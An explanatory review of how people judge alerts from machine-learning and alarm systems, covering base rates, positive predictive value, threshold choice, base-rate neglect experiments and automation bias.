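# How people judge patterns flagged by machine-learning systems: base rates, overtrust and what improves judgement

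## What an alert tells you, and how to work it out

Machine-learning systems learn from past examples how to sort new cases, and many are built to flag things for a person to check. Hospitals use them to mark possible tumours on scans, banks to pick out payments that may be fraudulent, police forces to match faces against lists of suspects, and scientists to search large datasets for correlations. Often a person, such as a radiologist or an investigator, then decides whether the flag is correct.

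People accept some alerts without checking them and ignore others wholesale. Researchers in psychology, medicine and alarm design were studying both mistakes well before the current wave of AI, and they still disagree about the causes. Judging whether someone trusts an alert too much requires knowing the probability that the alert is correct, which can be calculated. When a system is looking for something rare, most of its alerts can be false even if it performs very well by the usual measures.

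### Four outcomes, and the rates built from them

An alert, or flag, is an output that marks a case as the kind the system is meant to detect. Each case either is of that kind (real) or is not (harmless), and the system either flags it or does not, which gives four possible outcomes. A *hit* is an alert on a real case, and a *miss* is a real case with no alert. A *false alarm* is an alert on a harmless case, and a *correct rejection* is a harmless case with no alert.

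The *hit rate* is the share of real cases the system flags. The *false-alarm rate* is the share of harmless cases it flags. Parasuraman, Masalonis and Hancock (2000), in *Fuzzy Signal Detection Theory*, point out that these two numbers fully describe the system's performance, because every real case is either a hit or a miss and every harmless case is either a false alarm or a correct rejection. Medical papers call the hit rate "sensitivity" and one minus the false-alarm rate "specificity".

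Someone looking at an alert needs to know how likely it is to be real. The *positive predictive value*, or PPV, measures this as the share of flagged cases that are real. Neither the hit rate nor the false-alarm rate gives that share. The hit rate, for example, is the share of real cases that the system flagged. For cases the system doesn't flag, the *negative predictive value*, or NPV, is the share that are harmless. Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014) point out in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* that operators can roughly estimate the PPV and NPV from experience, since they see alerts and find out what came of them. The hit rate and false-alarm rate are harder to learn this way.

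The PPV and NPV depend on the *base rate*, or prevalence, which is the share of all examined cases that are real and is not a property of the system. As the base rate falls, the PPV falls and the NPV tends to rise. In the laboratory, Manzey and colleagues produced alarms with PPVs from 0.1 to 0.9 just by changing how often critical events occurred, and the NPV ranged from 0.98 to 0.41.

All this assumes a clear line between real events and false alarms, but often there isn't one. American aviation rules define a conflict between two aircraft as a separation under 5 nautical miles horizontally and 1,000 feet vertically. But Parasuraman and colleagues note that a controller with many aircraft climbing and descending may treat a pair 8 miles apart as urgent, and may not worry much about a pair 6 miles apart in level cruise. Someone has to draw the line before anyone can count false alarms, and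 moving it changes the base rate too.

### Bayes' theorem in counts and in odds

Take 10,000 cases of which 1% are real, and a system with a hit rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 5%. There are 100 real cases, and the system flags 90 of them. There are 9,900 harmless cases, and it flags 5% of those, which is 495. So the operator sees 585 alerts, of which 90 are real:

PPV = hits / (hits + false alarms) = 90 / 585 = 15.4%

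About 11 alerts in 13 are false, even though the system is working properly. Harmless cases outnumber real ones 99 to 1, so wrongly flagging even a small share of them produces many false alerts.

This is Bayes' theorem, the rule for turning the probability of the evidence given the truth into the probability of the truth given the evidence. Writing b for the base rate, h for the hit rate and f for the false-alarm rate, the same calculation without the 10,000 cases is:

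PPV = (b × h) / (b × h + (1 − b) × f)

The calculation is quicker with odds. Before an alert, the odds that a case is real are 1 to 99. An alert multiplies those odds by the *likelihood ratio*, which is the hit rate divided by the false-alarm rate, here 90/5 = 18. The odds after the alert are 18 to 99, or 2 to 11, which is again 15.4%. This method separates the effect of the alert (a factor of 18, whatever the base rate) from the odds beforehand. Scientific American's *The paradoxical math of false alarms* gives the example of a disease that affects one person in 1,000 and a test that wrongly comes back positive for 1% of healthy people. If the test catches every real case, the likelihood ratio is 100, the odds go from 1 to 999 to 100 to 999, and a person with a positive result has about a 9% chance of being ill.

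Now keep the 90% and 5% system exactly as it is and change only the population it works on.

| Base rate | Hits | False alarms | PPV | NPV | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9 | 500 | 1.8% | 99.99% | 95% |
| 1% | 90 | 495 | 15.4% | 99.9% | 95% |
| 50% | 4,500 | 250 | 94.7% | 90.5% | 92.5% |

An alert from this system is nearly worthless as proof in the top row and close to conclusive in the bottom row. A developer who tests the system on a collection of half real and half harmless cases will get the bottom row's result, but the buyer may well get the top row's.

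The last column shows accuracy, the share of all cases that the system classifies correctly. It is a bad guide to how trustworthy an alert is, because it barely changes between the rows and is lowest where the alerts are most trustworthy. When events are rare, accuracy mostly measures how well a system handles harmless cases, because nearly all cases are harmless. At a base rate of 1%, a program that never flags anything is right 99% of the time, which is better than this system's 95%. *Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* (2026) uses the same example, a model with 99% accuracy that detects no real cases, to explain why anyone predicting rare events should look at the PPV (which machine-learning papers call precision).

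The formula also shows that reducing false alarms can help more than raising the hit rate. In the 1% example, raising the hit rate from 90% to 100% lifts the PPV only from 15.4% to 16.8%, while halving the false-alarm rate to 2.5% lifts it to 26.7%. *HALLMARK* (2026) tested language models as checkers of the citations in scientific papers. If 2% of the entries in reference lists are bad, a flag from OpenAI's GPT-5.1 has a PPV of 4.0%, about double the chance before the flag, so about 24 of every 25 flagged entries are fine. Two DeepSeek models detected at least 89% of the bad entries, but at the same 2% rate their PPVs were below 3% because they flagged so many good ones.

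That 2% is itself an estimate, as base rates often are. Studies of bad citations mostly count affected papers (one found 53 among 4,841 papers at a large machine-learning conference), and a paper has many entries, so the rate per entry must be well below the rate per paper. Because the base rate is uncertain, it is sensible to compute the PPV over a range of plausible values. The ranking of the checkers stays the same across that range, but the share of their flags that are correct changes.

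### Moving the threshold

Most of these systems first compute a score, and someone chooses the threshold above which the system sends an alert. Signal detection theory separates the quality of the scores from the choice of threshold. Engineers developed the theory for radio receivers, and psychologists extended it to human observers in the 1950s.

Suppose the scores of harmless cases form a bell curve, and the scores of real cases form another of the same width, further to the right. The distance between the two peaks, in standard deviations, is the system's *sensitivity*, written d′ ("d prime"). (In medicine, "sensitivity" means the hit rate instead.) The position of the line is the *response criterion*. A common measure of it is β, the likelihood of a score exactly on the line among real cases divided by its likelihood among harmless ones.

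For the example system, a false-alarm rate of 5% puts the line 1.64 standard deviations above the harmless peak, and a hit rate of 90% puts it 1.28 below the real peak. So d′ is about 2.9, and β works out at 1.7. Now hold d′ fixed and slide the line. With 10,000 cases and a base rate of 1%, the counts to the nearest case are:

| False-alarm rate | Hits | Misses | False alarms | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
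| 20% | 98 | 2 | 1,980 | 5% |
| 5% | 90 | 10 | 495 | 15% |
| 2.2% | 82 | 18 | 220 | 27% |
| 1% | 73 | 27 | 99 | 42% |
| 0.1% | 43 | 57 | 10 | 81% |

This system can give you alerts that are mostly true or catch nearly everything, but not both. Only better scores can improve both at once, and even they have limits. With d′ at 4, an enormous separation, and a false-alarm rate of 1%, the hit rate would rise to 95%, but half the alerts would still be false.

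Researchers often summarise the whole range of settings with one number, the AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen real case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. For the example system it is about 0.98, which sounds superb, but it doesn't change with the base rate. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026), an analysis of tools that flag defendants as likely to commit violence, criticises major validation studies of pretrial risk scores for typically reporting the AUC and rarely the PPV at the thresholds courts use. That criticism seems fair, because a judge never has to pick the more dangerous of two randomly drawn defendants, one who will commit violence and one who won't.

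Collision warnings for drivers are the standard example of a good detector with a low PPV. In *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems*, Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba (1997) accepted that engineers had built sensitive warning systems with high detection rates and low false-alarm rates, but argued that the probability of a collision given an alarm could still be quite low because collisions are so rare. To take invented figures, if a real threat arose in one of every 10,000 situations assessed, a system with a hit rate of 99.9% and a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would give about ten false warnings for every true one.

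The need to warn people early makes the trade-off worse. An early warning gives the driver more room to brake or steer, but the earlier it comes, the greater the chance that the hazard would have cleared by itself (Jones and Hansman, 2007, *Approaches to Enhance Driver Situational Assessment Aids*). Similarly, a cockpit alert with almost no look-ahead time could be 100% accurate, but it would leave the pilot little time to act (Colcombe, 2006, *Integrating Imperfect Automated Aids into Multi-Task Situations*).

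In systems that match people against a list of suspicious attributes, the threshold is the number of matches required. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) models an innocent person's matches as chance events. If innocent people average two chance matches each (an illustrative figure), a threshold of five wrongly flags 5.3% of them, or 53,000 in a city of a million. A threshold of eight cuts that to about 1,100. False alarms fall very fast as the threshold rises, and the PPV approaches 100% if the threshold is high enough, but by then the system flags hardly anybody and misses most of the people it was meant to find.

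### When an improbable alert deserves a response

A low PPV does not by itself mean that you should ignore an alert. That depends on what the mistakes cost. Let p be the probability that the flagged case is real. If you act, you risk a needless action, with probability 1 − p. If you don't, you risk a miss, with probability p. Acting is the cheaper choice on average when

p × (cost of a miss) > (1 − p) × (cost of a needless action)

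which comes to

p > (cost of a needless action) / (cost of a needless action + cost of a miss)

If a miss is 20 times as bad as a needless action, responding is worthwhile when the PPV is above 1/21, or 4.8%. The alert with a PPV of 15.4% meets that threshold. Responding to all 585 alerts means 495 needless actions, while ignoring them all means 90 misses, which are as bad as 1,800 needless actions. An operator should therefore respond every time, even though about five in six alerts are false. In the population with a base rate of 0.1%, the same system's PPV is 1.8%, which is below the threshold. Responding to every alert there means 500 needless actions, while ignoring them all means 9 misses, which are as bad as 180 needless actions.

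By this reasoning, the operator should respond to every alert from a system or to none, unless something else distinguishes them. Manzey and colleagues call this pattern extreme responding and note that people often don't follow it. An operator who has access to other data can also check it before deciding, though checking takes effort.

The same weights determine where the designer should put the threshold. With a miss counted as 20 and a false alarm as 1, the settings in the threshold table total 2,020, 695, 580, 639 and 1,150 from top to bottom. The middle setting, with a false-alarm rate of 2.2%, has the lowest total. A PPV is an average over strong and weak alerts, so the weakest can fall below the 4.8% bar even when the average is above it. At the 5% setting, a case that only just crosses the threshold has a likelihood ratio of 1.7 and so a 1.7% chance of being real. The designer should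 raise the threshold until a case exactly on it has a 1/21 probability of being real. Even at this best threshold, 73% of alerts are false, so a high proportion of false alarms doesn't prove that someone set the system badly.

It isn't proof of good design either. According to Colcombe, rare events are a reason to set a high threshold, but costly misses are a reason to set a low one. In aviation, the threshold is usually set low for fear of missing a collision, so pilots get many false alarms. She adds that the cost of a miss is obvious, while the cost of false alarms is harder to determine. The calculation above set it at 1 per alarm, which leaves out any effect that one false alarm has on how people respond to the next alert.

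### Patterns mined from data

A program that searches a dataset for correlations is also an alarm system, and each "statistically significant" result is an alert. Statisticians call the hit rate *power*, which is the probability that a test detects an association that exists. They call the false-alarm rate the *significance level*, which is the probability that a test reports an association when there is none.

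Suppose a program tests 10,000 candidate associations, 1% of which are real, with 80% power at the customary 5% significance level. It finds 80 of the 100 real associations. It also wrongly reports 5% of the other 9,900, or 495. Of its 575 discoveries, 13.9% are real. A researcher who reads "significant at 5%" as "95% likely to be real" overestimates that likelihood by a factor of nearly seven.

The epidemiologist John Ioannidis argued along these lines that many published findings are false because researchers test hypotheses that were unlikely to be true to begin with. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* groups his argument with older medical warnings about screening for rare diseases. The share of discoveries that are false depends heavily on the base rate, which in exploratory work is usually a guess. If 5% of the candidates were real, the program would make 400 true discoveries and 475 false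 ones, so nearly half of its discoveries would be real.

Tightening the significance level, like raising any other threshold, reduces false findings but misses more real ones. Suppose all the real associations are equally strong. At a level of 0.1%, the program would report about 10 false associations and 31 true ones, so 76% of its findings would be real, but it would miss 69 of the 100 real associations. To make even one false finding unlikely among 10,000 tests, statisticians use a much stricter level, 5% divided by 10,000. At that level, the program would find about 4 of the 100.

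False alarms also distort later research when researchers use the flagged cases as data. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) examines datasets built by running a detector over raw records and keeping whatever it flags, such as moments when a market seems to react to an announcement. The average reaction measured from such a dataset includes the false alarms. With a PPV of 13.9%, and no reaction at all in the false cases, the measured effect would be about a seventh of the true one, and nothing in the dataset would show why. The paper proposes that such datasets include their prevalence, hit rate and false-alarm rate.

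### Two errors and four explanations

*Over-reliance* is following the system when it is wrong, and *under-reliance* is rejecting it when it is right. In a much broader review of how people use automation, Parasuraman and Riley call the corresponding habits misuse and disuse, and blame disuse largely on false alarms from systems whose designers set the threshold without considering the base rate. A single wrong decision is little evidence of poor judgement, because someone who responds to every alert that is likely enough to be worth acting on will still follow many false ones. Only the errors that a person could have avoided with the information and time available need explaining.

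There are four main explanations for how people respond to alerts, and they point to different remedies. The first is that people neglect base rates. When told that a system has a 90% hit rate, they assume a flag is about 90% likely to be real. The second is that people stop checking the evidence themselves because the machine has usually been right and checking seems a waste of effort. The third, more charitable explanation is that people who ignore alarms are responding sensibly to poor alarms. The fourth is that people consider the machine's evidence alongside their own but give it too much or too little weight, or count the same information twice.

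## The view that people ignore how rare the flagged event is

The first explanation of people's errors is that they ignore the base rate, or give it far too little weight, even when someone has just told them what it is. Psychologists call this *base-rate neglect*.

The view predicts that people will trust flags far too much when the flagged event is rare. Someone who ignores the base rate completely treats real and harmless cases as equally common. If a system has a 90% hit rate and a 5% false-alarm rate, they will think a flag is about 95% likely to be real. That is correct if half the cases are real, but if only 1% are, the true figure is 15.4%.

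Complaints about this mistake are older than the experiments on it. Bar-Hillel (1977), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy in Probability Judgments*, cites a 1955 warning by Meehl and Rosen that both the designers and the users of diagnostic tests judged the tests by their hit rates alone. She also cites Lykken's objection to companies that gave lie-detector tests to all their employees. If few employees are guilty, most of those who fail even a very accurate test can be innocent.

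### Engineers and lawyers

Kahneman and Tversky ran the best-known experiment, reported in *On the Psychology of Prediction* (1973). They told 85 people that psychologists had written short personality sketches of 30 engineers and 70 lawyers. They told another 86 people that there were 70 engineers and 30 lawyers. Everyone read the same five sketches, supposedly picked at random from the 100, and judged how likely each man was to be an engineer. One sketch described Jack, a careful, conservative father of four who liked carpentry, sailing and mathematical puzzles.

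Nobody needs to know how strongly Jack's hobbies point to engineering to check the answers. The sketch's likelihood ratio is the same for both groups, so it cancels out when you compare their odds:

(70/30) / (30/70) = 5.44

For any sketch, the second group's odds that the man is an engineer should be 5.44 times the first group's. If the first group thinks a man is 50% likely to be an engineer, the second should say about 84%. On average, the first group answered 50% and the second 55%.

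One sketch, of a man called Dick, gave no clue to his profession. The median estimate in both groups was 50%, although the right answers were 30% and 70%. When the same people had no sketch, they answered 30% and 70%. So they understood the base rate but stopped using it once they had a description of the individual to read, even an uninformative one.

Kahneman and Tversky thought people were judging by resemblance, or *representativeness*, so if Jack seemed like an engineer, they concluded that he probably was one. Another experiment tested this more directly with a sketch of a student, Tom W., who was tidy, dull and fond of science fiction. One group ranked nine fields of graduate study by how similar Tom was to a typical student in each, and 114 psychology graduate students ranked them by how likely he was to be studying each. The two rankings were almost identical, with a correlation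 of 0.97. More than 95% of the psychology students thought Tom was more likely to be in computer science than in humanities or education, although a third group estimated that humanities and education had about three times as many students. The psychology students made these judgements despite having little faith in the kind of personality test that the sketch came from.

Kahneman and Tversky also told some people that predictions from sketches like these were right 55% of the time, and told others 27%. The second group was less confident in its first choices (56% against 70%), but its rankings were no closer to the base rates. By analogy, learning that a detector is unreliable might make someone less sure of its flags without making them think about how rare the flagged event is.

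### Doctors, students and a lion detector

Resemblance can't be the whole explanation, because people make similar errors when they are given only numbers. In 1978, Casscells, Schoenberger and Graboys told 60 doctors and medical students at Harvard teaching hospitals about a disease that affects 1 person in 1,000 and a test with a 5% false-positive rate, then asked how likely a person with a positive result was to have the disease. If the test never misses a case, then in 1,000 people it should flag the one who is ill and about 50 who are not, so the answer is about 2%. Only 18% of the respondents got it right.

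In Communications of the ACM, Koby Mike and Orit Hazzan turned this into a question about machine learning. They described an algorithm that never misses a photo of a lion but wrongly flags 5% of photos of other animals. It runs on a dataset in which one photo in 1,000 shows a lion. They asked 98 students on data science or machine learning courses for the probability that a flagged photo shows a lion. The correct answer is again about 2%, and 39% of the students chose it from a list of options. The most common wrong answer was 95%, which 32% chose.

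The students did better than the Harvard respondents, but the comparison was not an even one. The students could see the right answer among the options, and more than half of those who chose it cited Bayes' theorem in their explanations. More strikingly, most of the students got the question wrong, even though they were training to build such systems and the question gave them every number they needed and no distracting story.

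A student could arrive at 95% in at least two ways. They might assume that lions and other animals are equally common, which makes the odds that a flagged photo shows a lion 100 to 5, or about 95%. Or they might read "5% of other animals are flagged" as "5% of flags are other animals". This second mistake is the *inverse fallacy*, which confuses the probability that a real case is flagged with the probability that a flagged case is real, or, as here, makes the same confusion about harmless cases. It is easy to make, and Mike and Hazzan themselves at one point describe the 5% as the probability that a photo contains no lion when the algorithm has detected one. Read literally, that would make 95% the right answer.

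Breast-screening figures can separate the two mistakes. Von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025), in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, give the standard example of a 1% base rate, an 80% hit rate and a 10% false-alarm rate. A positive mammogram is then about 7% likely to be right. Assuming equal base rates would give an answer of 89%. Mistaking the hit rate for the probability that a positive result is right (the PPV) would give 80%, and von Felten and colleagues say physicians make this error, among others.

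Shavit (2026), in *Two base rates, two weights*, splits the calculation behind the inverse fallacy into two steps. To get from the hit rate to the PPV, you multiply by how common real cases are and then divide by how common flags are. People who give the hit rate as the answer skip both steps. Shavit argues that people can adjust too little at either step separately, and that adjusting too little for how common flags are makes a common signal seem more predictive than an equally good rare one. If so, a system that flags a lot would look better than it is. Shavit has designed an experiment to separate the two errors but has not yet run it.

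### Why the base rate seems irrelevant

Bar-Hillel offered a third mechanism, which relies on neither resemblance nor confusion. Her main example is a puzzle about a cab involved in a hit-and-run accident. In the city, 85% of cabs are Blue and 15% are Green. A witness says the cab was Green, and tests show that the witness gets either colour right 80% of the time. In effect, the witness is a detector of Green cabs with a likelihood ratio of 80/20 = 4. The odds that the cab was Green rise from 15 to 85 to 60 to 85, which is a probability of 41%. The median answer was 80%, and only about a tenth of the respondents came close to 41%.

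People can combine uncertain evidence when they want to. When Bar-Hillel described two witnesses who disagreed, one right 80% of the time and the other 70%, nearly everyone gave an answer between 50% and 60%. She concluded that people leave out base rates because they think they *should*. They rank information by how relevant it seems to the case and disregard the less relevant item. The witness's report seems more relevant than the 85% figure because it is about this particular cab rather than cabs in general.

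She tested the idea by keeping the numbers and changing the story. In one version, a pumping station has two motors, one of which has caused 85% of past breakdowns. After a new breakdown, a device that is right 80% of the time points to the other motor. The base rate here seems to describe the motors themselves, and the median answer was 40%, very close to the correct answer. In another version, she kept the cabs but made the evidence less specific. The victim hadn't seen the cab's colour but had heard an intercom, which 80% of Green cabs and 20% of Blue cabs have. The median answer was 48%.

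These results support the relevance account, though less cleanly than the two examples suggest. Bar-Hillel ran seven problems of this sort with 220 people. The median answers ranged from 38% to 75%, and the most common answer was still 80%. Changing the story got many people to use the base rate, but a good number answered as before.

The relevance account fits alerts well, because a flag is about a particular scan or payment, while the prevalence describes scans or payments in general. It also suggests that people would use the prevalence more if it were presented as a fact about the case in front of them, such as how often this particular account has been involved in fraud.

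### Base-rate neglect as a theory of over-reliance on AI

Mikhaylova, Turchi and colleagues, in *Bayesian reasoning for overcoming over-reliance in AI-assisted decision making*, proposed in 2025 that over-reliance on AI is a form of base-rate neglect. In their model, the system's suggestion is evidence that the user should combine with the conclusion's prior probability, using the system's hit rate and false-alarm rate. Someone who over-relies on the system ignores the prior, either by treating all the possibilities as equally likely or by committing the inverse fallacy.

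An advantage of this definition is that it can be applied without knowing whether the system was right. Researchers usually measure over-reliance by counting how often people accept wrong advice, which is impossible when nobody will learn the right answer for years, if ever. Mikhaylova and colleagues would look at people's reasoning instead. They also sketch a prototype interface, to be tested, that asks for the user's own probability, shows the system's suggestion and reliability, and then calculates the combined probability. A slider lets the user try out different priors.

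They define the base rate too broadly. Their "prior" includes any relevant background information that the user fails to weigh, including clues the system can't see. A doctor who forgets that a disease is rare and a doctor who never looks at the patient's notes would both be neglecting this prior. But these are different failures, and telling the second doctor how common the disease is wouldn't make them read the notes.

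### An experiment with a biased disease detector

Von Felten and colleagues tested how people use base rates when working with actual machine-learning models. Forty-six lay people in the United Kingdom diagnosed fictitious patients with a common cold, influenza or dengue fever, a tropical disease spread by mosquitoes. Participants saw which of ten non-specific symptoms each patient had and made a first guess. Then they saw the AI's diagnosis and could change their answer.

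The participants had read that people typically catch more than one cold a year and have influenza more than once in their lives. They had also read that dengue was "very rare", with six locally acquired cases reported in Europe.

Each participant worked through 60 patients with each of two models, in random order. The researchers had trained one model on equal numbers of cases of the three diseases and the other on data in which about 90% of the cases were dengue. On new cases, the balanced model was right 82% of the time and the dengue-heavy one 73%. For the experiment, however, the researchers picked 30 right and 30 wrong diagnoses from each model, so that the two appeared equally accurate and differed only in the kinds of mistakes they made. The researchers did not tell the participants about the skewed training data.

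Before seeing any advice, participants chose dengue less often than a cold, at odds of 0.63 to 1, and chose influenza and colds about equally often. Advice from the balanced model reduced the odds of dengue by about a fifth. Advice from the dengue-heavy model multiplied the odds by a factor twice as large (an odds ratio of 2.00), so they rose. After advice, the odds of dengue against a cold were about 0.5 with the balanced model and 1.1 with the dengue-heavy one, calculated by multiplying the terms of the statistical model and leaving aside changes over the session.

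The influence also carried over from one patient to the next. As people went on working with the dengue-heavy model, they chose dengue more often even in their first guesses, before they had seen the model's diagnosis. With the balanced model, they chose it less often over time. Von Felten and colleagues conclude that a biased AI and a biased human make each other worse.

It isn't clear that they found base-rate neglect. Participants did use dengue's rarity at the start, although far less than they would have if they had taken the figure of six cases in Europe literally, since they would then hardly ever have chosen dengue. The equal numbers of cold and influenza diagnoses are better evidence of neglect, because the stated rates were very different and the symptoms did little to distinguish the two.

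The cases participants saw could explain their later drift towards dengue. The researchers had generated equal numbers of cases of each of the three diseases. The set shown with the balanced model kept those proportions, so about a third of its supposedly European patients had dengue, and the set for the other model over-represented dengue. A participant who kept seeing dengue diagnoses could reasonably conclude that the disease was more common among these patients than in Europe as a whole, and sticking to the stated rates would have meant being wrong about every dengue patient.

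This also complicates the study's measures of reliance. When their first guess was wrong and the AI was right, participants switched to the right answer 55% of the time with the balanced model but only 12% with the dengue-heavy one. When their first guess was right and the AI was wrong, they kept their answer 58% of the time with the balanced model and 75% with the dengue-heavy one. So with the dengue-heavy model, people followed bad advice less often, and their main error was rejecting good advice. The study counts this as under-reliance, but if much of the good advice was "dengue", rejecting it was sensible for someone who believed the stated prevalence.

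How the models were presented also matters, because half the advice was wrong. This made it possible to measure both kinds of error, but it gave people more reason to distrust the advice than either model's real accuracy would. The sample was small, and the analyses of base-rate neglect were exploratory because the researchers had changed their methods after registering the study. They acknowledge that anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number or answer one has just seen, could explain some of the results. Isolating neglect would require changing the stated prevalence while keeping the patients and advice the same, just as Kahneman and Tversky changed the stated proportion of engineers while keeping the personality descriptions the same.

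### Do people really ignore base rates?

Koehler (1996), in *The base rate fallacy reconsidered*, complained that psychologists had been "oversold" on the idea that people ignore base rates. He reviewed the experiments, including the one with engineers and lawyers, and concluded that people almost always use base rates to some extent. They use them more when the rates are reliable and more informative than the evidence about the individual. They also use them more when they have learned the rates from experience, as alarm operators often do, or can think of them as counts of cases.

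He has a point about the word "ignore". The difference between 50% and 55% in the engineer experiment was statistically significant, so the base rate had some effect. But on a log-odds scale, where Bayes' theorem becomes addition, the shift was only about 12% of what it should have been, and Kahneman and Tversky called the effect "minimal". "Underweight" is therefore a better description than "ignore", but someone who underweights a base rate of 1 in 1,000 this badly will still believe far too many flags.

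Kwon, Shleifer and co-authors showed in 2025 that people's answers to standard statistical problems tend to cluster around several different values, which an average can also hide, and that irrelevant changes in wording can shift the answers. They argue that people attend to the features of a problem that stand out and use only the statistics connected with those features. If so, the same person may use a base rate in one version of a problem and not in another, so there may be no fixed amount of neglect to measure.

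Koehler's other objection is that the stated base rate may be the wrong one. Real base rates are often ambiguous, unreliable or unstable, and applying Bayes' theorem mechanically isn't rational if its assumptions don't hold. Gigerenzer, Hell and Blank (1988), in *Presentation and Content*, had already pointed out that the 30 to 70 split in the engineer problem matters only if someone chose the sketches at random. A participant who doesn't assume this has less reason to use the split. Bar-Hillel also accepted that if you know the proportion of Blue cabs in the part of town where the accident happened, you may use that instead of the figure for the whole city.

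The Harvard question is open to the same complaint. Doctors usually test people who have symptoms, among whom the disease is much more common than in the general population. If 1 in 10 of the patients a doctor tests has the disease, a positive result from the same test means a 69% chance of illness. Doctors who gave high answers may have been relying on their experience of such patients, although the question told them to assume they knew nothing about the person's symptoms. Even then, an answer of 95% would be right only if about half the people tested were ill.

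I find the objection much less convincing for the lion detector. The question gives the proportion of lions in the dataset the algorithm runs on, so there is no other base rate to prefer, and 61% of the students still got it wrong. *Throwing out the baby with the bathwater?* (1996), a reply to Koehler, called his critique persuasive but possibly overstated, and defended both laboratory experiments and Bayes' theorem as a standard. That seems fair. Experiments like the lion question show that people make the error when the right answer is beyond dispute, but not how often they make it at work, where the prevalence is uncertain and they have other information to use.

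### What if the false-alarm rate is the problem?

Krynski and Tenenbaum (2007) agreed that people give the wrong answers, but argued that the difficulty is with false positives rather than rarity. In their view, people reason in terms of causes and struggle with false positives that seem to have none. For example, the statement that a test wrongly flags some healthy women doesn't explain why it does. If people are told that harmless cysts can look like tumours on a scan, they have two possible causes for a positive result and can ask which is more common.

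If they are right, people can use the base rate once they have something to compare it with. Their account also suggests explaining what sets off the false alarms instead of repeating how rare the event is. That may be easy for a smoke detector near a kitchen, but it is harder for a machine-learning system whose developers don't know why it flags some harmless cases.

In *Toward a more nuanced understanding of probability estimation biases* (2023), Branch and Hegdé tried to measure how much the base rate, hit rate and false-alarm rate each contribute to people's probability estimates. They ran four experiments with 23 people in total. In one, participants estimated the probability of cancer from the verdict of a computer system that reads mammograms. The others involved a breathalyser and drones that looked for snipers. The researchers showed participants the three rates and the system's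 verdict, and varied these from trial to trial, except that they kept the hit rate fixed in three of the experiments.

Together, these factors explained 30% to 45% of the variation in people's answers. No single factor accounted for more than 53% of the explained variation, and none accounted for significantly more than an equal share. Branch and Hegdé conclude that blaming the errors on any one cause, including base-rate neglect, is statistically untenable.

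I think this goes too far. Under Bayes' theorem, how much each number should influence the answer depends on how widely the experimenters vary it, so an equal share could still be much too small. Most of the variation also remained unexplained. Still, the study makes it hard to believe that everyone makes the same mistake. The paper also contains a small piece of evidence for the inverse fallacy, because its introduction defines the true positive rate as the probability that a patient has cancer given a positive diagnosis, which is the PPV. The methods section defines it correctly.

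These experiments concern how people interpret a flag for something rare, which is only part of the behaviour in question. People also have to judge the cases that aren't flagged. Consider again the system with a 90% hit rate and a 5% false-alarm rate, at a base rate of 1%. An unflagged case is 99.9% likely to be harmless, but someone who assumed that half of all cases were real would put this at only 90.5%. Neglecting the base rate therefore can't explain why someone would stop checking unflagged cases, because it should make people trust the system too little on those cases and check them more than they need to.

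## The view that people stop checking the machine

Base-rate neglect is an error in interpreting a flag. The second explanation is that people who work with a mostly accurate system rely on its output instead of checking for themselves, so they accept its false flags and miss whatever it failed to flag.

*Automation bias* means relying on a system's output instead of looking for evidence and weighing it oneself. *Complacency* means checking a system less often than its error rate and the stakes warrant. An *error of commission* is following a wrong alert when other available evidence contradicts it, as when a radiologist reports a harmless shadow as a tumour because software marked it. An *error of omission* is missing a real problem because no alert came, even though other evidence pointed to it, as when a radiologist overlooks a visible tumour because the software left it unmarked.

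*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) recounts an early demonstration, a 1992 experiment in which Mosier and colleagues gave pilots a simulated engine fire. An automated checklist wrongly advised the pilots to shut down the engine that was not on fire, and 75% of them did so, although other cockpit indicators contradicted the advice. With a traditional checklist, 25% made the same mistake, so some pilots would have shut down the wrong engine even without the automated advice.

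Skitka and colleagues later found both kinds of error among students doing simplified flight-monitoring tasks. According to *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?* (Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues, 2009), the experimenters told participants that the automated aid was not completely reliable but that all the other instruments were. Many still followed the aid when the instruments contradicted it. They could have avoided these errors by using what they had been told and siding with the instruments every time. Few studies of real workplaces can show that people's errors were avoidable.

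### Why people would stop looking

The simplest explanation is that checking takes time and effort and usually confirms the system's output, so people learn to skip it. Skitka and colleagues thought that an automated cue makes people less likely to look for other information, or to process all the information they have when a problem is complicated. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease medicine, cites them to explain why doctors might miss false information made up by a chatbot.

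People may also be busy with something else. Alberdi and colleagues cite Wickens and Dixon, who doubted that operators are complacent at all. In their account, operators know the aid is imperfect and depend on it anyway to keep their attention for other tasks, especially when the workload is high. Divided attention can't be the whole explanation, because a review by Lyell and Coiera, which Jovchevski and colleagues summarise, found automation bias in people who had only one task, such as looking for cancer on a scan or interpreting a heart trace.

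A third possibility is that people defer to the machine. Dzindolet and colleagues asked people to predict how well an automated aid and a human assistant would do at the same task, and most expected the aid to do much better. Seeing the aid make mistakes can reduce that trust. But when the researchers explained why the aid might err, people trusted it more, even though they knew it had made twice as many errors as they had.

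Finally, a flag can change how people interpret what they see. A small bulge on an artery might be an aneurysm or just the place where a vessel branches off, and it may look more like an aneurysm once software has outlined it. Someone who is swayed by the outline has still checked, but not independently of the flag. This is hard to tell apart from not taking in the evidence at all. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, treated attention as central to both complacency and automation bias. But according to Jovchevski and colleagues, the two reviewers found little evidence on whether people who make errors of commission give the contrary evidence too little weight or look at it without registering it.

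Alberdi and colleagues describe some other ways people can make errors of omission, even without trusting the machine. They had studied software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms. Increasing such a tool's hit rate usually produces more false alarms too, and the time radiologists spend working out why each mark is there leaves them less time to search the rest of the image. They may then miss a cancer they would have found without the software. Some of the people who made errors in this study said they mistrusted the tool.

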